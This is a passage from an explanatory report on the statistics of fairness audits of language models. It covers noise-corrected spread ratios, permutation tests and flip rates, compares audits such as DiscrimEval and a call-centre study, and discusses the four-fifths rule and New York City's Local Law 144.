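The term G(x)^k is the chance that all k scores are at or below x, and (1 − G(x))^k is the chance that they are all above it. Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance that x falls between the lowest and highest scores. Adding another score can widen the gap between them but never narrow it, so the expected gap grows with k. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six, which is 2.25 times as large.

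Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each decision has an independent chance π of being a yes, the probability that k decisions are not all the same is 1 − π^k − (1 − π)^k. When π is 10%, this is 18% for two decisions and 46.9% for six, which is 2.60 times as large. The table shows the ratio of the result for k groups to the result for two runs when the groups do not differ.

| Groups | Spread of scores | Non-unanimous decisions, π = 50% | Non-unanimous decisions, π = 10% |
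|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

As yeses become rarer, the factor for decisions approaches half the number of groups. But the calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of a yes, while most real noise comes from prompts where yes and no are about equally likely. In a real audit, the factor for six groups may therefore be nearer to 1.94 than to 2.60.

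To correct the mistake, an auditor can compare the spread across the six groups with the spread of six draws from the model's own noise. Morla and colleagues simulate those draws from the differences between repeated runs, scaled to the amount of noise in each profile, so they do not have to assume the noise follows a bell curve. A corrected ratio of 1 means the spread across the groups is no larger than noise alone would produce.

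Morla and colleagues also use a permutation test to check whether some groups consistently score lower than others. They average each group's scores over all the profiles and take the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They then shuffle the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and recompute the gap after each shuffle. If names have no effect, every order of the labels is equally likely, so the real gap should look like a typical shuffled one. The test cannot use the spread because shuffling labels does not change the highest or lowest score in a profile.

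### Results from 7,909 decisions

The audit covered three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model run at temperature zero. It used 24 profiles for hiring and 12 each for lending and triage, with two or three runs of each prompt. Of the five prompt versions, one asked for a direct decision, one added neutral instructions to make the prompt longer, and the others asked for step-by-step reasoning, a simulated panel discussion, or a decision with the option of requesting more information. Only Haiku and Llama were tested with every version in every domain, which left 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt in the main analysis.

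The correction removed most of the apparent disparity. In a wider set of 40 results with some overlapping data, 32 spreads were larger than the noise between two runs, but only 10 were larger than the noise among six runs. In the main analysis, the 23 combinations with a reliable noise estimate had corrected ratios from 0.68 to 2.40, with a median of 0.88. Only two had a 95% interval entirely above 1.

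Eleven intervals were entirely below 1. If the noise estimate is right, ratios should be about 1 or higher, because a group effect can only widen the expected spread. The noise estimate was therefore probably somewhat too high in those cases, possibly because some of the repeated runs took place two months apart, in June and August 2026. The difference between those runs may include changes in the model or its settings as well as random noise.

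The permutation test picked out four different combinations, all of them in hiring.

| Model and prompt | Corrected ratio | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, because without adjustment one or two of the 34 would fall below 0.05 by chance if names never mattered. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four combinations, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

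### When there is almost no noise to divide by

The other 11 combinations, all involving Llama, had no reliable ratio. In five, the model gave the same score every time the researchers repeated a prompt, so the ratio's denominator was zero. In the other six, the noise was so small that the ratio meant little. One hiring result had a ratio of 17.2, with an interval from 5.4 to 55.7, although the spread was only 1.2 points out of 100. Haiku had a spread of 14.6 points with the step-by-step prompt, but its noise was so large that the ratio was 1.02. An employer would have more reason to worry about Haiku's spread, since a candidate's score could depend heavily on luck.

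Repeated runs also do not capture a model's sensitivity to wording. If a model is nearly deterministic, dividing by the noise between runs can make that sensitivity look like a large group effect, so a paraphrase would be a better baseline.

Morla and colleagues set these six ratios aside because the expected noise spread was below 0.25 points. They admit this cutoff is crude, since it treats a 100-point hiring score and a five-point triage score alike. They also advise readers to discount the two ratios whose intervals were above 1. Both came from Llama, whose noise varied greatly between profiles.

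### Why the spread and the permutation test disagree

The two ratios above 1 had adjusted p-values of 0.67 and 1.00 in the permutation test, and the four combinations with significant p-values all had ratios below 1. These results are compatible because the spread measures how far apart the scores are within a profile, while the permutation test checks whether the same groups score low across profiles.

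Suppose noise in a model's scores has a standard deviation of 4 points and one group's names lower every score by 2 points. The expected spread among six names rises only from about 10.1 to 10.4 points, which is too little to notice. But the standard error of a group's average over 24 profiles with two runs each is about 0.6 points, so a 2-point deficit is noticeable.

Suppose instead that one name in each profile loses 10 points, but the name belongs to a different group each time. The spread is large, but the group averages are about equal, so the permutation test detects no difference between groups. Morla and colleagues call this scatter, not disparity. An applicant who lost 10 points because of their name might still object, for the same reason that a high flip rate matters even when flips hurt both groups equally.

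### How far to trust the hiring result

The finding about white men's names is the opposite of what such audits usually test for, and Morla and colleagues treat it cautiously. They wrote half of the hiring profiles after collecting the first results, and white men's names also came last on the new half when they pooled the data. But none of the four combinations was significant on the original 12 profiles alone. Two Haiku results just missed significance, with white men lowest in one and Black men lowest in the other.

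The permutation test shows only that the groups differ somewhere. It does not identify the lowest group, so a group picked afterwards as the lowest may be lowest only by chance. Each group had only five names, so a reaction to particular names could look like a reaction to a group. Names also signal social class and familiarity. The number of significant results also depends on the analysis. The researchers changed which results to count together after noticing that their original plan used some data twice. The plan as first worded would have given six significant results, and a stricter correction only three.

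The audit was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. With 24 profiles and two runs each, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. For the smaller shift, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each. The lack of significant results in lending and triage is therefore evidence only against large effects.

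The choice of reference group affected the decisions as well as the scores. Across the 34 combinations, the highest pairwise flip rate was 20.8% when the reference was white men and 25.0% when it was the group with the highest selection rate. The share of profiles without a unanimous decision reached 29.2%.

One combination had a ratio of selection rates below the common threshold of 0.8. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Morla and colleagues note that this is one result in 34, that the 24 invented profiles do not represent real applicants, and that the threshold does not account for sampling error. They regard it as support for the score result but not as independent confirmation, because both come from the same profiles.

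The percentages correspond to 24 and 31 of 48 decisions, a gap of seven. Ten of the 24 profiles were deliberately borderline. If Sonnet's decisions on those ten had been coin tosses and its other decisions had been the same for every group, the highest and lowest of the six groups would typically have differed by five or six decisions.

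## How do auditors, software and regulations choose a measure?

Few auditors explain why they subtract flip rates or divide them. All five teams of authors that Yeh and colleagues asked had used differences because earlier papers did. Many auditors probably copy their measure from a tutorial or software library. Regulators have tended to prefer ratios, but they apply them to selection rates, not flip rates.

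Researchers often copy a formula along with the method it belongs to. Yeh and colleagues give two examples from research on training fair models. Donini and colleagues limited the difference between two groups' false negative rates to a tolerance τ, while Zafar and colleagues required the smaller selection rate to be at least 1 − τ times the larger. Most researchers evaluate the trained model with the measure they used in training, so they can miss a problem that only the other measure would reveal. Using τ in both limits also makes them look equally strict, but for the same τ the limit on the ratio is stricter, as shown earlier.

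### What the call-centre audit reports

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had their 18 models answer 30 yes-or-no questions about call transcripts, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. They report a flip rate for each model and each kind of edit. Averaged over the models, changing the agent's gender flipped 6.8% of answers, and changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0%. Adding cultural cues to the name change, such as a few words of Spanish, raised the ethnicity figure to 9.7%. The highest rate, 16.4%, came from adding notes about the agent's past coaching, which are unrelated to identity.

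The figures for gender and ethnicity are hard to compare because gender has two versions, and therefore one pair, while ethnicity has six versions and 15 pairs, which the researchers average. Suppose the models treated five ethnic groups identically and the sixth differently. Ten of the 15 pairs would have no flips, and the other five would need to average 18% to produce the overall average of 6.0%. The ethnicity average would be lower than the gender rate, even though one ethnic group had a much larger problem.

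If an average of 6.0% of pairs differ, this implies that the six names did not all get the same answer for between 10% and 18% of transcripts. The range depends on how the answers split, because 5 of the 15 pairs differ when one answer is unlike the other five, and 9 differ when the split is three against three.

A reader cannot calculate a difference or a ratio between groups from these averages, because they do not give a separate rate for each group. For gender, the net difference could be anything from zero to 6.8 points in either direction. The audit's second measure, the average absolute change in a score, has the same limitation. For example, the model's stated confidence moved by an average of 4.1 points out of 100 when the agent's gender changed. That figure would be the same whether women always got the higher score or men and women each got it half the time.

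### Two things readers can recalculate

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also report how often each model changed its answer when they repeated a prompt unchanged. A reader can use this noise floor to correct the flip rates with the formula from the section on noise, F = (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e).

| Model | Flip rate | Noise floor | Corrected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
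| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.9% | 9.0% | 2.3% |

The researchers name Claude 4 Sonnet as the fairest model and DeepSeek-R1 as one of the least fair, but the correction reverses their order. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 is fairer, because in a very noisy model a real effect of the cue may barely raise the flip rate above the floor. The correction does show that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku have different problems despite their similar flip rates, as the researchers point out.

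Claude 4 Sonnet's low rate also calls for caution because the researchers used the same model to check whether each edited transcript kept its original meaning. It rejected 20% of the edits for ethnicity and religion. It had already judged the remaining transcripts equivalent to the originals, so it may have been less likely than other models to treat them differently. Human reviewers agreed that at least 98% of the edited transcripts kept their meaning, but that check does not remove this possible advantage.

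The researchers also report how many points each model's flip rate changed when a prompt asked the model to be fair. The table shows this change divided by the model's original rate, assuming that the changes start from the published averages.

| Model | Original flip rate | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.2% | −4.2 | −68% |
| Nova Lite | 10.8% | −3.9 | −36% |
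| Nova Pro | 9.9% | −3.7 | −37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4% | −2.5 | −46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.0% | −1.3 | −10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.6% | +0.3 | +2% |

The order of Nova Lite, Nova Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet reverses when the reduction in flip rate is measured in percent instead of percentage points. The prompt worked better on Nova Lite if the aim is to avoid as many flips as possible, but better on Claude 4 Sonnet if the aim is to remove the largest share of flips. Readers can use either measure because the audit reports the original rates as well as the changes.

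### Changes without the original rates

An older Google study leaves out the original rates. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a list of about 15,000 identity terms and used it to train filters for toxic comments. Their training method, counterfactual logit pairing, penalises a filter for scoring a comment differently when an identity term changes or disappears. They tested three versions: one deleted terms on a short keyword list, one deleted terms found with the longer list, and one replaced those terms with others.

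They report the flip rate of each new filter minus that of the original filter, in percentage points.

| Version | Overall | Black | Homosexual | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete keywords | +0.37 | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.32 |
| Delete terms from longer list | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| Replace terms from longer list | +0.34 | +0.36 | −0.30 | +0.26 |

Klu and Sethi report positive overall changes for every new filter, which by their definition means that each flipped slightly more often than the original. Their conclusion that deleting terms from the longer list leads to consistently fewer flips is true in comparison with the keyword version, but not with the original.

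The table also cannot show whether any of the filters became more equal. With the second version, the rate for "Black" fell by 0.09 points and the rate for "homosexual" by 0.74, so the first rate minus the second rose by 0.65 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the rates started:

- If they were 3% and 5%, they became 2.91% and 4.26%. The gap shrank from 2 points to 1.35, and the smaller rate rose from 60% of the larger to 68%.
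- If they were 5% and 3%, they became 4.91% and 2.26%. The gap grew from 2 points to 2.65, and the smaller rate fell from 60% of the larger to 46%.

The relative size of the improvement is just as unclear. A drop of 0.74 percentage points would remove about a quarter of the flips if the original rate was 3%, but only about a twentieth if it was 15%. Reporting the original filter's rates in one extra row would have answered all these questions.

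Klu and Sethi say they replicated the set-up of a guide to counterfactual logit pairing from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. They also say the software could generate only one counterfactual per comment, which limited their test of replacing terms. A tool can therefore affect which groups an audit compares as well as how it reports the result.

### What the software calculates

TensorFlow's model-analysis tools include a flip rate and a flip count. They report changes from a positive to a negative decision separately from changes in the other direction, and they treat a score above 0.5 as positive unless the user sets another threshold. These counts match b and c, the flips against each group, only if all the original prompts belong to the same group. If some records were changed from men's to women's and others from women's to men's, a change from positive to negative is a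 flip against women in the first set and against men in the second, so the auditor has to split the data by original group before adding up the flips.

LangFair, an open-source library from the health company CVS, compares the written responses to two counterfactual versions of a prompt by their wording, meaning and sentiment. These measures are useful for a chatbot that writes paragraphs, but they do not reliably indicate the flip rate, because a small change in wording can reverse a decision and two very different texts can recommend the same thing.

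Other libraries compare groups but do not start from flips. Fairlearn offers both a difference and a ratio of selection rates and lets the user choose. In its documentation's example of 18 invented records from three groups, the selection rates are 75%, 50% and 50%, so the difference is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.67. Amazon's Clarify has a flip test that gives a net difference between matched people.

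An auditor can still use Fairlearn to compare flip rates. Its MetricFrame tool calculates any measure for each group, then subtracts or divides the results. The user normally supplies the correct answers and the model's predictions. If the auditor instead enters the decisions on the original prompts as the "correct answers" and the decisions on the edited prompts as the "predictions", the error rate is the flip rate.

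Treating Fairlearn's 18 records this way gives the following result.

| Group | Pairs | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| b | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| c | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |

The lowest and highest flip rates differ by 42 points, and their ratio is 0.44. Groups b and c have the same selection rate for the edited prompts, but c's flip rate is almost twice b's.

Fairlearn's "equalized odds" function compares groups on the true positive rate and the false positive rate and, by default, returns the larger of the two differences. If the decisions on the original prompts are the true labels and those on the edited prompts are the predictions, these rates become the share of yeses that stay yes and the share of noes that turn into yes. The largest difference between groups is 0.2 for the first rate and 1.0 for the second, so the function returns 1.0, the worst possible value. But that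 value depends on only three records, because group a had two original noes, which both flipped, and group b had one, which did not.

Some tools also come with ranges for what counts as fair. The documentation for Holistic AI's Python library describes differences in selection rate from −0.1 to 0.1 as acceptable, and ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. If these ranges were applied to flip rates of 4% and 2%, the difference of 0.02 would be acceptable, but the ratio of 2 or 0.5 would not. The result for a ratio can also depend on which rate the user puts on top, because the upper limit is 1.2 rather than 1.25, the reciprocal of 0.8.

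### Anthropic's log-odds

Anthropic's DiscrimEval, a 2023 test of high-stakes decisions, uses probabilities rather than flip counts. The researchers recorded the probability that Claude 2 would answer yes to questions such as whether to approve a loan, and converted each probability to log-odds. They then used a regression to estimate how much each age, gender and race changed the log-odds compared with a 60-year-old white man. The sign of each estimate shows whether the model favours that group over him.

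Log-odds have no ceiling, so they are easier to average over all 70 scenarios, including those where the model almost always says yes. But readers cannot tell from the average how many decisions are affected. The table shows what an increase of 1.0 in the log-odds would mean for three scenarios.

| Chance of a yes for the baseline person | Chance after the increase | Difference | Smaller chance over larger |
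|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points | 0.40 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 0.68 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points | 0.97 |

The same log-odds effect would therefore break the 0.8 limit in the first two scenarios but not in the third. If the model always gave its more probable answer, the decision would stay the same in the first and third scenarios. The second starts from an exact tie, so neither answer is more probable at the start. Publishing the baseline probabilities beside the estimates lets readers convert between the measures.

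### The four-fifths rule

The threshold of 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". In the example with 1,000 hiring pairs, the model selected 34% of applications under an A name and 38% under a B name. The ratio is 0.89, so the model would pass.

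The rule is not a complete test of discrimination. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on few people. Fairlearn says that failing the rule does not prove illegal discrimination, that passing it does not prove fairness, and that using the rule outside US employment law is invalid.

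An employer can also break the law by trying to correct the ratio. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because the candidates who qualified were nearly all white. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from the federal hiring rules. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis gives the effective date as July 31 and expects only a limited practical impact on private employers. Federal agencies must still use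 job-related selection procedures.

According to National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on discrimination at work, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC says its action would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

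The Civil Rights Act would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the act's provisions on disparate impact still protect workers screened by AI. These provisions cover practices that disadvantage a group even if the employer did not intend it. Burrows's central question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, which neither a flip rate nor a selection rate can show. An employer might therefore still calculate the ratio as a warning sign but would have less reason to treat 0.8 as an official limit.

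### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

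The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 without breaking it. It also doesn't require counterfactual pairs, and auditors normally use records of real applicants. The ratio therefore reflects differences in applicants' qualifications and backgrounds as well as the effect of a name or pronoun on the tool's output. It could be low for a model that never flips, or 1 for a model that often flips in both directions.

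Dividing by the highest rate also makes the results sensitive to chance, as in the earlier simulations with several groups. Seven racial categories and two sexes give 14 combinations. If every combination had a true selection rate of 30% and 100 applicants, the lowest and highest measured rates would typically be about 22% and 38%, a ratio of about 0.59, even though the tool treats all 14 equally. The city lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

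### Why 0.8 does not work for flip rates

The four-fifths rule compares how often groups receive something they want. A flip can be good or bad for the person affected, so a higher flip rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower chance of success. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts flips or unchanged decisions. As shown earlier, flip rates of 4% and 2% fail the 0.8 limit, but the corresponding rates of unchanged decisions, 96% and 98%, pass it.

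Sorting the flips by whom they hurt does not solve the problem, because the rule depends on how many applicants succeed in both versions. With y for the pairs with two yeses, the ratio of selection rates is (y + c)/(y + b). If A is the group with the lower rate, the model passes as long as

b ≤ 0.25y + 1.25c

The table keeps the earlier 80 flips against A and 40 against B, in 1,000 pairs, and changes only y.

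| Pairs with two yeses | Selection rates, A and B | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 34%, 38% | 0.89 | Pass |
| 100 | 14%, 18% | 0.78 | Fail |
| 20 | 6%, 10% | 0.60 | Fail |

All three models have a flip rate of 12%, a net difference of 4 points and a direction ratio of 2. The first model passes only because its rate of yes answers is higher. With 300 pairs in which both answers are yes and 40 flips against B, it could have up to 125 flips against A and still pass.

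The call-centre audit shows how lenient the rule can be when yeses are common. The researchers balanced the questions so that about half the correct answers were yes. Suppose a model also says yes half the time on average. Its ratio of selection rates falls below 0.8 only if the rates are further apart than 44.4% and 55.6%, a gap of 11.1 points. The net difference cannot exceed the flip rate, so such a model could not fail with a flip rate below 11.1%. A typical model in the audit, with a flip rate of 6.8% for gender, would pass even if every flip hurt women.

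### Limits in percentage points

A fixed limit on the difference gives the same result whether an auditor compares flip rates or rates of unchanged decisions. But the usual limits of 5 or 10 points are round numbers with no stronger justification than the 0.8 ratio, and their strictness depends on how often the model's decisions flip. A 10-point limit on the gap between two flip rates is looser than the 0.8 ratio whenever the larger rate is below 50%. Most published flip rates are well below that, so the 10-point limit will rarely change the result of an audit that also uses the ratio.

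*EQUITRIAGE* set a 5% limit on the flip rate itself, rather than on the gap between groups, and attributed anything below it to chance. In the call-centre audit, the noise floors ranged from 0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 9% for DeepSeek-R1. With a 5% limit, an auditor would dismiss real effects in the first model and count noise as bias in the second, so it makes more sense to measure the noise floor for each model.

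An auditor can instead set the limit on a gap between groups by choosing how many extra flips are acceptable. If a company screens 50,000 applicants from group A, a limit of 5 percentage points allows 2,500 more flips than group B's rate would produce. To allow only 100 more, the company would need a limit of 0.2 points.

Such a strict limit is hard to test. If flip rates are around 4%, an audit with separate samples would need roughly 150,000 pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point gap. Detecting a 5-point gap, from 4% to 9%, would take fewer than 400 pairs per group. This may partly explain the appeal of 5-point limits, but a small audit that finds no 5-point gap cannot rule out hundreds of extra flips among 50,000 applicants.
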